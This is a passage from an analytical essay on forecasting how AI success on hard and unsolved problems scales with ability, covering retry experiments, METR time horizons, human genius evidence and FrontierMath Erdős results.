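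Independence can fail even if the model starts afresh each time. The 0.09% is an average over problems of the same difficulty, and the model's chance on each one may be quite different. Suppose there are 100 such problems, and the model has a 9% chance on one and no chance on the other 99, which still averages 0.09%. After 1,000 attempts at each, the model has almost certainly solved one problem and will never solve another, so the success rate is 1%, not 60%.

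METR's data look more like this example than like 100 equal chances. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption behind METR's fit "certainly wrong", but say the success curves may still be right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run passed or every run failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Shared conditions, such as a fault on the machines that day, could cause some of this. Zhao compared runs launched together with runs launched at different times and found no clear difference, but the test was too weak to detect a modest one. The more likely explanation is that a model's chance on most tasks is close to either 0% or 100%. A comment on the LessWrong post *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* points out that we should expect this pattern if a task requires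 success on many subtasks at once.

The main experiments on retries are in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. The models are old and small by current standards, but the pattern in the results is still informative.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
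|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| every Pythia model, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

These are big gains. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model solved more bugs than the best system of the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. But if Gemma-2B had had the same 0.02% chance per attempt on every programming problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them, not 7.1%. Retrying did not help the Pythia models, and Brown and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contained too little code.

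Recognising a correct answer mattered as much as producing one. The programming tasks came with automatic tests that could identify any correct attempt, but the mathematics problems did not. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But someone using the model has to pick one answer. Picking it by majority vote or by another model's scores raised the success rate over the same range from 40.5% to 41.4% at most.

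For very hard problems, even a good checker may accept more wrong solutions than correct ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 1 in 1,000 incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at the problem 7 units away, it will accept on average about 0.9 correct solutions and 1 incorrect one, so an accepted solution is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The checker's false acceptance rate has to be well below the model's success rate. A program that checks every line of a formal proof can achieve such a low rate, but a tired human referee probably can't.

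Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why retries pay off more slowly across a whole benchmark than on one problem. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a benchmark, the shortfall often shrinks only as a power law:

−ln(coverage) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 1, halving that share takes twice as many attempts, but if b is 0.3, it takes about ten times as many.

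Schaeffer and colleagues prove that b depends on how many problems are nearly impossible for the model. The power law appears if the number of problems with a single-attempt chance of success close to p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. A smaller b means more nearly impossible problems, which make up most of what remains after the others are solved. They found this concentration of near-zero chances in the Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems, and in attempts to trick leading models into breaking their safety rules. One Llama model had no such concentration because every prompt in the set eventually tricked it, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

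A forecaster can use this to predict the result of many attempts from the results of fewer. The method is weak for near-impossible problems. If a model has failed a problem 10,000 times, its chance of solving it on each attempt could be 1 in 50,000 or exactly zero, so the forecaster has to assume a shape for the part of the distribution that nobody has measured.

### Many steps in a row

A long proof or a big piece of software consists of many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If all n steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of success is s^n. For a task with 50 steps, that chance is 0.5% when each step is 90% reliable, 60% at 99%, and 95% at 99.9%. Going from 90% to 99% on each step therefore makes success on the whole task more than 100 times as likely.

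Catching errors matters as much as avoiding them. If a model makes a mistake in 10% of steps but detects and fixes 80% of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 98% per step, and its chance of getting all 50 steps right in a 50-step problem rises from 0.5% to 36%.

Compounding is also a reason to doubt the logistic curve for long tasks. Suppose the curve is exactly right for each of the 50 steps. The table shows how the chance of completing the whole task then changes as the model's ability moves away from the level at which it succeeds half the time.

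| Ability relative to the 50% level | Logistic curve | 50 logistic steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit above | 73% | 77% |
| level | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit below | 27% | 16% |
| 7 units below | 0.09% | less than 1 in 10^60 |

Near the middle, the curve for a chain of steps looks like a slightly steeper logistic curve. Seven units below the middle, success is so unlikely that no feasible number of attempts would help. If open problems are like this, even the normal curve greatly overestimates the chance of solving them. The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that one failed step ruins the whole attempt. These assumptions are too strict for most real work, but the calculation shows that the logistic curve can't describe both the individual steps and the whole problem.

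Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding steps to METR's data. If an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time, its success rate decays like a radioactive isotope:

P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

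METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, not 3 times. So success falls off more gradually with length than a half-life implies, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate in favour of the Weibull curve:

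P = 2^(−(t/h)^c)

If c is 1, this is the half-life model. If c is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute (the hazard) falls as the task goes on. The fitted values of c were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. At ten times the 50% horizon, the half-life model gives a success rate of 0.1%, while a c of 0.6 gives about 6%. The logistic curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right, which matters because much useful work needs 99% reliability.

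The fitted curve doesn't show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 37% on five-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks, where the squaring rule would predict 14%. The risk appears to fall with length only because the agent has already failed most of the harder tasks at five hours. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the first paper, and Zhao proves that METR's success curves can never rule out a risk that rises within each task.

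Zhao tries to distinguish the two explanations by checking how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, succeeding twice is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long, but if the risk rises as the task goes on, the longer task is harder. For the five strongest models in METR's first public data release, the results suggested a rising risk. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the task lengths, and the sign of rising risk disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. Even a clear result would not settle the question, because the difficulty for AI might grow faster than the time people need.

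Varying the length of the same kind of task is a more direct test. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 attempts. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with length, as the half-life model predicts. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a critical length, and then their success rate collapsed. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. These thresholds are a worry for forecasters, because a model could be near-perfect at every length tested so far and still collapse at a slightly longer one.

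### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Compounding is also relevant to an older dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this abruptness often came from the scoring rule.

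Suppose models must produce a ten-digit answer, and successive models get each digit right 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. If a benchmark gives credit for each correct digit, the scores are those percentages, and progress looks smooth. If it gives credit only when all ten digits are right, the scores are 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90%. On this second benchmark the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

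Critics are right that a jump in an all-or-nothing score doesn't show a jump inside the model, but people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A proof with one false step, for example, doesn't prove the theorem. Partial scores, such as the share of correct digits in an arithmetic answer, can improve smoothly, but they help a forecaster only if someone has been measuring them. With an unsolved problem, nobody knows which intermediate steps to score. Experts may not be able to tell whether a partial result is a useful lemma or a dead end until somebody has the full solution.

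The scoring rule also can't explain every jump. A model that learns a general method for addition, instead of memorizing examples, might improve abruptly on every digit at once. Rescoring old benchmarks can show how often this happens, but only for tasks where partial credit makes sense.

### What the formulas leave out

All these formulas assume that trying harder or more often eventually works. But some problems need an idea that the model won't produce however many times it tries. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the necessary idea is within a model's reach, and that if it is, the model will succeed within a few thousand attempts. Then even a million attempts give only a 5% chance of success. For a better model, that 5% might become 6% or 90%, and we can't tell which from a success curve fitted to easier problems. The Pythia models may have failed all 10,000 attempts at every programming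 problem in the same way, because they lacked the necessary knowledge of programming.

A problem can also become easier while ability stays the same, so a single number may not describe its difficulty over its whole history. Mathematicians worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and within a decade Andrew Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem. Wiles was a great mathematician, but he didn't need to be far better than everyone who had failed in 1800, because he had tools that they lacked.

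On the logistic curve, if a new result lowers a problem's difficulty from 12 units above a model's ability to 7, the same model's chance of solving it rises from 6 in a million to about 900 in a million. People and AI can both make problems easier for each other in this way. A model that proves many minor results might therefore make a famous problem solvable without coming close to solving it directly. This could make progress on hard problems faster than the curves imply, but also less predictable, because it depends on which results happen to connect.

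A problem may need several abilities at once. An average across abilities can then overstate both the chance of success and the gain from progress. Suppose a problem needs three abilities, and the model has an independent 50% chance of being good enough in each. Its chance of solving the problem is 12.5%. If one ability improves by 5 units and the others don't change, the chance rises to about 25%. Further gains in that ability add almost nothing, because the other two now limit the chance of success. The average has risen by 1.7 units, and a logistic curve based on it would predict a rise from 12.5% to 43%.

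### How many problems are there at each difficulty?

To predict how many new problems a better model would solve, we would need to know how many problems there are at each level of difficulty, as well as how the chance of success depends on ability.

The choice of link function doesn't affect the gain from extra ability when problems are spread evenly over an unlimited range of difficulty. With 50 problems per unit of difficulty, for example, each extra unit of ability adds exactly 50 to the expected number solved under any of the three curves. A thick-tailed curve gives the model more successes on hard problems and more failures on easy ones, and the two cancel out.

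Real lists of problems are unlikely to be that even. The table shows three imaginary lists of 1,000 problems. On each list, today's model would solve about 35 problems if it tried every problem once. The other columns show how many a better model would solve, as predicted by the logistic curve.

| Problems on the list | Today | +2 units | +4 units | +6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evenly spread from 0 to 20 units above today's model | 35 | 106 | 201 | 300 |
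| 70 level with the model, 930 at 15 units above it | 35 | 62 | 69 | 70 |
| 58 level with the model, 942 at 5 units above it | 35 | 96 | 310 | 747 |

A forecaster would see quick progress and then little or none on the second list, and progress that speeds up sharply on the third. Every row has the same models and the same formula for their chance of success. Today's results are not enough to tell the lists apart, and the first and third still look much alike after the first improvement.

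Benchmarks can't fill this gap, because their designers choose how many easy and hard questions to include. Lists of open problems are biased too, because people have already removed the problems they find easy. The remaining problems should be hard for people, but they needn't be equally hard for AI, and some have stayed open mainly because nobody spent a week on them. The first model to reach a new level of ability can therefore solve a backlog of problems that have been open for years. Suppose a list has 50 problems at each unit of difficulty and starts 6 units below the model's ability. The model would solve about 300 of them in one pass. A model one unit better, trying the whole list again, would be expected to solve only about 50 more.

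## What does human intelligence suggest about small differences in ability?

People have attempted unsolved problems for far longer than AI has, and a few people account for a large share of the successes. Differences in ability still matter near the top of the human range, and they multiply across the stages of a piece of research, but there is no clear sign that achievement rises more steeply with ability there than lower down. Some forecasters go further than this evidence supports, concluding that a little more ability near the top brings far more achievement, so AI could suddenly become much more useful as it passes that level.

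### The Einstein argument

The LessWrong post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* starts from Albert Einstein's work in 1905, when he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid), published special relativity and derived E = mc² from it, all while working full-time in the Swiss patent office. The post argues that Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at reasoning and seeing deep connections but achieved far more than they did, and concludes that around his level, small changes in intelligence lead to large changes in what someone can accomplish.

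The post adds that Einstein's brain had much the same design as any other physicist's and didn't need three times as much training. Doubling a model's training compute seems like a bigger change than having a brain 6.4 standard deviations above average instead of 5.4, yet it isn't obvious that doubling the compute would turn a great physics professor into an Einstein. So either each new ability around genius level makes the next quicker to learn, or brains gain more from small changes than today's AI models do. The post concludes that forecasts based on compute are unlikely to work well, because they ignore the gap between Einstein and ordinary people. The argument doesn't require AI that improves itself.

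Nobody measured how far ahead Einstein was. A commenter suggests that the first premise comes from assuming a bell curve, on which the most intelligent person is probably only slightly ahead of the next. With about 1.7 billion people alive in 1905, the expected gap between the top two is about 2.4 IQ points. But the gap is small partly because test makers scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve.

The chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If success in physics followed the same curve, a 2.4-point lead would raise the odds of solving a problem by only about 23%, and Einstein would have needed a lead of about 26 points to solve ten times as many very hard problems as his nearest rival. So either success in physics rises much more steeply with ability than success on test questions does, Einstein was much further ahead than the bell curve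 suggests, or something other than ability widened the gap.

### Priority, easy discoveries and kinds of talent

Being first could have widened the gap between Einstein's record and those of other physicists. If one physicist would solve a problem in ten years and another in eleven, the first gets a famous theory and the second gets nothing, though their speeds differ by only 10%. A commenter on the post argues that Einstein's record is therefore almost no evidence of how capability depends on intelligence in general.

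This explains some of Einstein's discoveries better than others. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity, so someone else might well have completed it soon. The explanation fits light quanta less well. Max Planck had introduced quantised energy in 1900, but most physicists rejected Einstein's idea for years. Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed its predictions, but he still insisted that it had no theoretical basis. The doubts mostly ended only after Arthur Compton's work in 1923, so it's hard to believe that anyone else would have proposed light quanta within a year of Einstein.

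The objection also weakens the theory behind the forecast more than the forecast itself. Even if an AI system's chance of solving a problem rose gradually with ability, the first system to slightly surpass the best people might still solve a backlog of open problems in a short time.

Another commenter asks why there haven't been many more breakthroughs like Einstein's, given how many able people now do research. The commenter thinks earlier scientists probably made the easier discoveries, so the same mind would achieve less today. Someone replies that willingness to spend years on a risky or unfashionable problem is also scarce, so some fairly easy discoveries may remain. Either way, the absence of another year like Einstein's 1905 suggests that how much extra ability achieves depends heavily on which problems are open. It is weaker evidence about the success curve, because the remaining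 problems may have become harder as the number of researchers grew.

Einstein may also have had a different kind of talent, not just slightly more of a common one. The mathematician John von Neumann apparently envied Einstein's intuition for physics, though Einstein lacked his mathematical skill. If Einstein was far ahead in the ability that mattered most, the first premise is false.

One commenter argues that a small variation in the brain could make someone much better at abstract physics, because evolution had little reason to make people good at it. Developers, by contrast, already train AI models hard on abstract reasoning, so the commenter thinks they have probably found most of the easy gains. That is plausible, but the success of reasoning training shows that developers can miss a large gain for years.

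### Children in the top 1%

A single genius is a poor sample, and the best evidence on differences near the top comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes five groups with more than 5,000 participants in total. Very able children all score near the maximum on ordinary school tests, so Stanley's team gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university admissions test designed for pupils four or five years older. A mathematics score of 390 out of 800 put a child in about the top 1%, which left 410 points to distinguish between children within that group.

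The researchers could then test the threshold hypothesis, the idea that extra ability stops mattering beyond a certain point. The first three groups contained children from about the top 1 in 100, 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000. By age 33, about 25% of the first group, just over 30% of the second and just over 50% of the third had doctorates, including law and medical degrees, compared with about 1% of Americans in general.

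Because the groups came from different years, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) also compared people within the first two groups. The bottom quarter averaged 455 on the mathematics test and the top quarter 620. Two decades later, the top quarter had more doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities. This is strong evidence against a threshold within the top 1% above which more ability makes no difference.

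RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from a company that sells IQ tests, gives figures attributed to a 2009 paper by Lubinski. The top quarter's advantage over the bottom quarter was 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents and between 4.55 and 4.97 for publications. The page presents these as "times more likely", but they may be odds ratios, which the study's directors use for such comparisons, as in Lubinski and Benbow (2021). Odds ratios overstate how many times more likely a common outcome is. If 20% of the bottom quarter had doctorates, 3.56 times the odds would mean that 47% of the top quarter had them, a little over twice as many people.

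These figures allow a rough check of the Einstein argument. On a bell curve, the middle of the top quarter of the top 1% is about 10 IQ points above the middle of that group's bottom quarter. A 10-point lead multiplies the odds of answering a typical IQ question correctly by about 2.4, and here it was associated with about three times the odds of a patent. So the odds of achievement rose slightly faster with IQ than the odds of answering a test question do, but far too slowly for 2.4 IQ points to make an Einstein. Still, if the odds of a patent tripled with every 10 points, a 30-point lead would multiply them by 27.

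The study can't show what happens at the very top, because some of the most able group reached the SAT's maximum score at age 12 and the greatest achievements are too rare to analyse. One participant won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, at 31, but one person isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell's *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015) counts 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents in two groups after four decades, but these totals don't show whether a few people produced most of the work.

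Selecting only very able people also causes restriction of range, which makes a relationship look weaker because everyone in the sample is similar. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it predicts much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. A weak correlation between test scores and success among working scientists therefore wouldn't show that ability hardly matters. The SAT reduces this problem because children who would get the same score on a school test get different scores on the SAT.

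Some of the differences could have other causes, since a high score at 12 may bring encouragement and a place at a better university. Park and colleagues' *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) partly addresses this by comparing people whose highest degrees were at the same level. Among 1,586 participants, those with higher early scores were still more likely to have a patent or scientific publication. But two people with doctorates may still have had very different teachers, money and contacts.

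Interests matter too. Lubinski and Benbow compared children who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics with graduate students from leading American science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, 19.0% of the first group had patents, compared with 26.6% of the graduate students, who had already chosen careers in which people often file patents. Even groups with similar scores can differ. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) reports that 15% of the original study's most able group held patents, compared with 9% in a separate sample of 259 equally gifted children from Duke University's talent search.

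The study gives some support to the idea that Einstein had an unusual kind of talent. Park and colleagues (2007) found that the balance between children's mathematical and verbal scores predicted whether their later creative work would be in science or the humanities. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* concludes more generally that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while the pattern of their abilities predicts the field. A test of the wrong ability can miss exceptional people. The psychologist Lewis Terman rejected Luis Alvarez and William Shockley from an earlier study of gifted children because their scores on a largely verbal IQ test were too low. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

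### Shockley's eight hurdles

Shockley proposed an explanation for why some scientists produce so much more than others. In 1957 he published counts of papers and patents from his own laboratory and several others, which showed that most researchers had produced little and a few had produced a great deal. According to *The range of human intelligence* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

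An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, explains his model. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the changes the journal wants. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second, and so on, then

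output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average person. Being 10% better at each roughly doubles output. The model also explains why output is lognormal, since the logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve.

The same arithmetic applies to a long task in which every step must succeed, and it produces large gaps in achievement without any special threshold. If the 2.4-point lead from earlier raised the chance of clearing each hurdle by 23%, the leader would produce a little over five times as much as the runner-up. The same multiplication applies to average scientists, so it gives no reason to expect a sudden change at Einstein's level. The effect is largest for hard work, because someone who already clears a hurdle 90% of the time can't raise that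 chance by 50%.

The model may not be the right explanation. Commenters on the essay suggest the Matthew effect, in which early success brings money and attention that make later success easier. Others suggest collaboration, which lets one person put their name on many people's work. Any of these processes could produce a few very productive scientists, so we can't tell from the counts alone which is responsible. The number of papers is also a poor measure of discovery, since Einstein's reputation from 1905 rests on a handful of papers. Several of the hurdles also have little to do with intelligence. If a more intelligent scientist is 50% better at only four of the eight, the advantage is about 5 times, not 26.

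### How wide is the human range?

Another argument for a sudden rise starts from the claim that the range of human intelligence is narrow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on the full scale of possible minds. The distance looks large to us because we mostly compare people with one another. If he is right, AI that approaches the bottom of the human range should soon pass the top.

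AI Impacts compared this with records of how long AI took to cross the human performance range in particular tasks. The records cover chess (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), ImageNet (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020) and two other games (AI Impacts, 2020).

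| Task | Part of the range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| chess | beginner to superhuman, 1957 to 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman, before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 years |
| draughts | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet, naming what is in a picture | untrained to trained person, 2012 to 2015 | 3 years |

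AI crossed the human range on ImageNet so quickly partly because that range is much narrower than the one in chess. Untrained people labelled about 81% of the pictures correctly and the best trained person 94.9%, a gap of about 1.5 units of log-odds. In chess, the gap between a beginner's Elo rating of 800 and the human record of 2,882 is about 12 units. The human record on ImageNet is also weak, because nobody trains for it from childhood as top chess players do for chess.

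The chess data can also be used to test directly for a jump just above the level of the best people. Computers gained about 43 Elo points a year while crossing the human range, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, after they had passed it. The 1957 rating is uncertain, and Elo is a logarithmic scale, but a jump at the world champion's level should still have been visible.

One AI system can cross the range of human ability much faster than the whole field did. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed people within hours. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* doesn't count this as a fast crossing, because other programs had reached the lower human levels decades before. That is the right way to count when predicting when AI will reach a given level, but AlphaZero's training time matters more to someone worried that a model could pass through the whole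 range between two safety checks.

AI's slow progress through the human range in these games may not be a good guide to current models. The games are narrow tasks, and language models have moved up the human range much faster on IQ-style questions. For many other tasks, it is hard to measure how long AI took to cross the human range because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, developers sometimes test their programs only against experts.

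Yudkowsky's argument and the Einstein argument both rely on how similar human brains are. AI Impacts replies that this similarity is little evidence of how hard it is to improve an intelligent system. Each generation has new harmful mutations, so people would differ in ability even if the brain's design were extremely hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine is more likely to make it worse than adding a random part is to make it better. Perhaps Einstein's brain had fewer faults than another physicist's. The gap between them would then reflect the damage a few faults can do, and we couldn't infer from it how easily an engineer could build something better than Einstein.

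This also weakens the post's conclusion about compute. Fixing a fault in how a model learns could greatly improve the model without more compute, and a forecast based only on raw compute would miss that gain. A forecast based on effective compute would count it as algorithmic progress, but might not predict when it would come. The example of Einstein doesn't show, however, that such gains become larger or more frequent near genius level.

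### Where people stop being a useful guide

Good IQ data stop at about 145, below the level where the Einstein argument begins. On a bell curve, only about 1 in 3.5 million people would score above 175, so finding a hundred of them would mean testing about 350 million. Lubinski and Benbow write that IQs extend beyond 200, and that the top 1% therefore contains more than a third of the whole range. But a bell curve would put only about one person in 76 billion above 200, so such scores must come from a different scoring method. Nobody can use them to check whether Einstein was slightly or much more intelligent than his rivals.

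Models also have strengths and weaknesses that rarely occur together in a person. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that could write code and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter replied that a model released the next day passed the same test, and others argued that AI would soon surpass people at nearly everything, which would make a single scale good enough. Particular failures do go out of date quickly, but a scale that works once AI is better at nearly everything doesn't help much to predict what happens before then.

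In Shockley's model, one weak ability could greatly limit an AI system's output. A system that was twice as good as a human researcher at seven of the hurdles, but only a hundredth as good at recognising a worthwhile result, would have 2⁷ × 0.01, or about 1.3, times the researcher's output. If the next version were a tenth as good as the researcher at recognising a worthwhile result and otherwise unchanged, its output would be nearly 13 times the researcher's, even though the average of its eight abilities would have risen by less than 1%.

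## What has happened when AI models tried problems nobody had solved?

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, all of which have known answers. When Epoch AI gave the model one attempt, on a fixed budget, at each of 68 unsolved problems, it solved two. Four other leading models solved none. OpenAI says a newer model it built has since solved hundreds of open problems, but mathematicians have checked only some of the proofs. AI can clearly solve some problems that people had worked on for decades. It is much harder to say how often it succeeds, because companies usually choose which problems to try and which results to publish.

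### Known answers and open problems

Each Tier 4 problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set shrank from 50 problems to 43 in June 2026, when Epoch AI removed seven and corrected 12 others. Two of the 43 are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%.)

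OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and can see some of the problems, which is a reason to be wary of its models' scores. There was no sign that this access helped an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI couldn't.

The open problems come from a separate benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved. Bloom picked 68 that he considered both difficult and important. Each had to be a problem whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

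A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, which ends when it succeeds, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Astra, which also held the ECI record with a score of 166, solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had done well on Tier 4, scoring 88% and about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

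These results fit the logistic success curve. Astra's log-odds of success were about 3.7 on Tier 4 and −3.5 on the Erdős problems, so if both benchmarks have the same slope, the Erdős problems are about 7 log-odds units harder than Tier 4. Fable 5, which scored 88% on Tier 4, would then have about a 0.5% chance of solving each Erdős problem and about a 69% chance of solving none of the 68.

But this isn't much of a test, because the 7-unit gap comes from Astra's own result. Nobody could have told from Tier 4 alone whether the gap was 4 units or 14. Astra would have solved about 29 problems with a gap of 4, and almost certainly none with a gap of 14. Some of the gap comes from the format, since writing a complete proof in Lean is much more work than giving an answer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős in 18 pages, and the Lean version later ran to 1.2 million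 lines, mostly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite.

### How little two against none establishes

If Astra and Fable 5 were equally able, each of the two successes would have been equally likely to come from either model, and both would have come from Astra about a quarter of the time. A model with a true success rate of 3% would also solve none of the 68 about 13% of the time. Comparing Astra with all four other models is more informative, because if all five were equally able, both successes would have come from Astra only about 4% of the time.

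Epoch AI also ran Astra on the same problems many more times, with larger budgets and different set-ups. In total, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
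| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These repeats are better evidence that Astra is the stronger model. In the benchmark run, Astra solved two problems, 74 and 126. It then solved them in all eight further attempts, while Fable 5 had failed its single attempt at each. If the two models were equally likely to solve these problems, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time, even without counting Astra's first two successes. That figure is rough because the set-ups varied, and it applies only to these two problems, not to mathematics in general.

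Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems in the table. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems failed. Astra's average chance of success on those 56 is therefore probably below 2% per attempt. As in the earlier experiments on retries, the chances were high on a few problems and close to zero on most, so the 3% average describes neither group well.

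All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, but produced only two and a half times as many solutions.

The score also depended on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Epoch AI didn't count the solution because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, and Epoch AI's software had metered its spending at about half the true rate. With a limit of $410, Astra would have been credited with solving three problems.

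Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. One example is 1, 2, 4 and 8, where the largest number is half of 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets where the largest number was 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that very large sets can bring this percentage as close to zero as you like.

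### Earlier trials

The first big claim about AI and Erdős problems was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website only meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had usefully found existing papers that he had missed, but it had produced no new solutions.

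Adamczewski and Bloom describe a later, more systematic trial in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers and Google DeepMind had by then written in Lean. The agent settled nine, or 2.5%, and Lean confirmed every one. Because some statements were parts or variants of the same problem, the nine came from seven problems, and only four of those are unambiguously solved.

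Other trials have used questions that mathematicians had answered but not published. The First Proof project collected such questions from researchers' own work, so no model could have seen the proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten first-round questions. Experts had given OpenAI's models feedback during the work, although the project's rules forbid mathematical help from people. Some outside entrants had also worked through the questions with a model for a week, which made it hard to tell how much of the mathematics was the model's.

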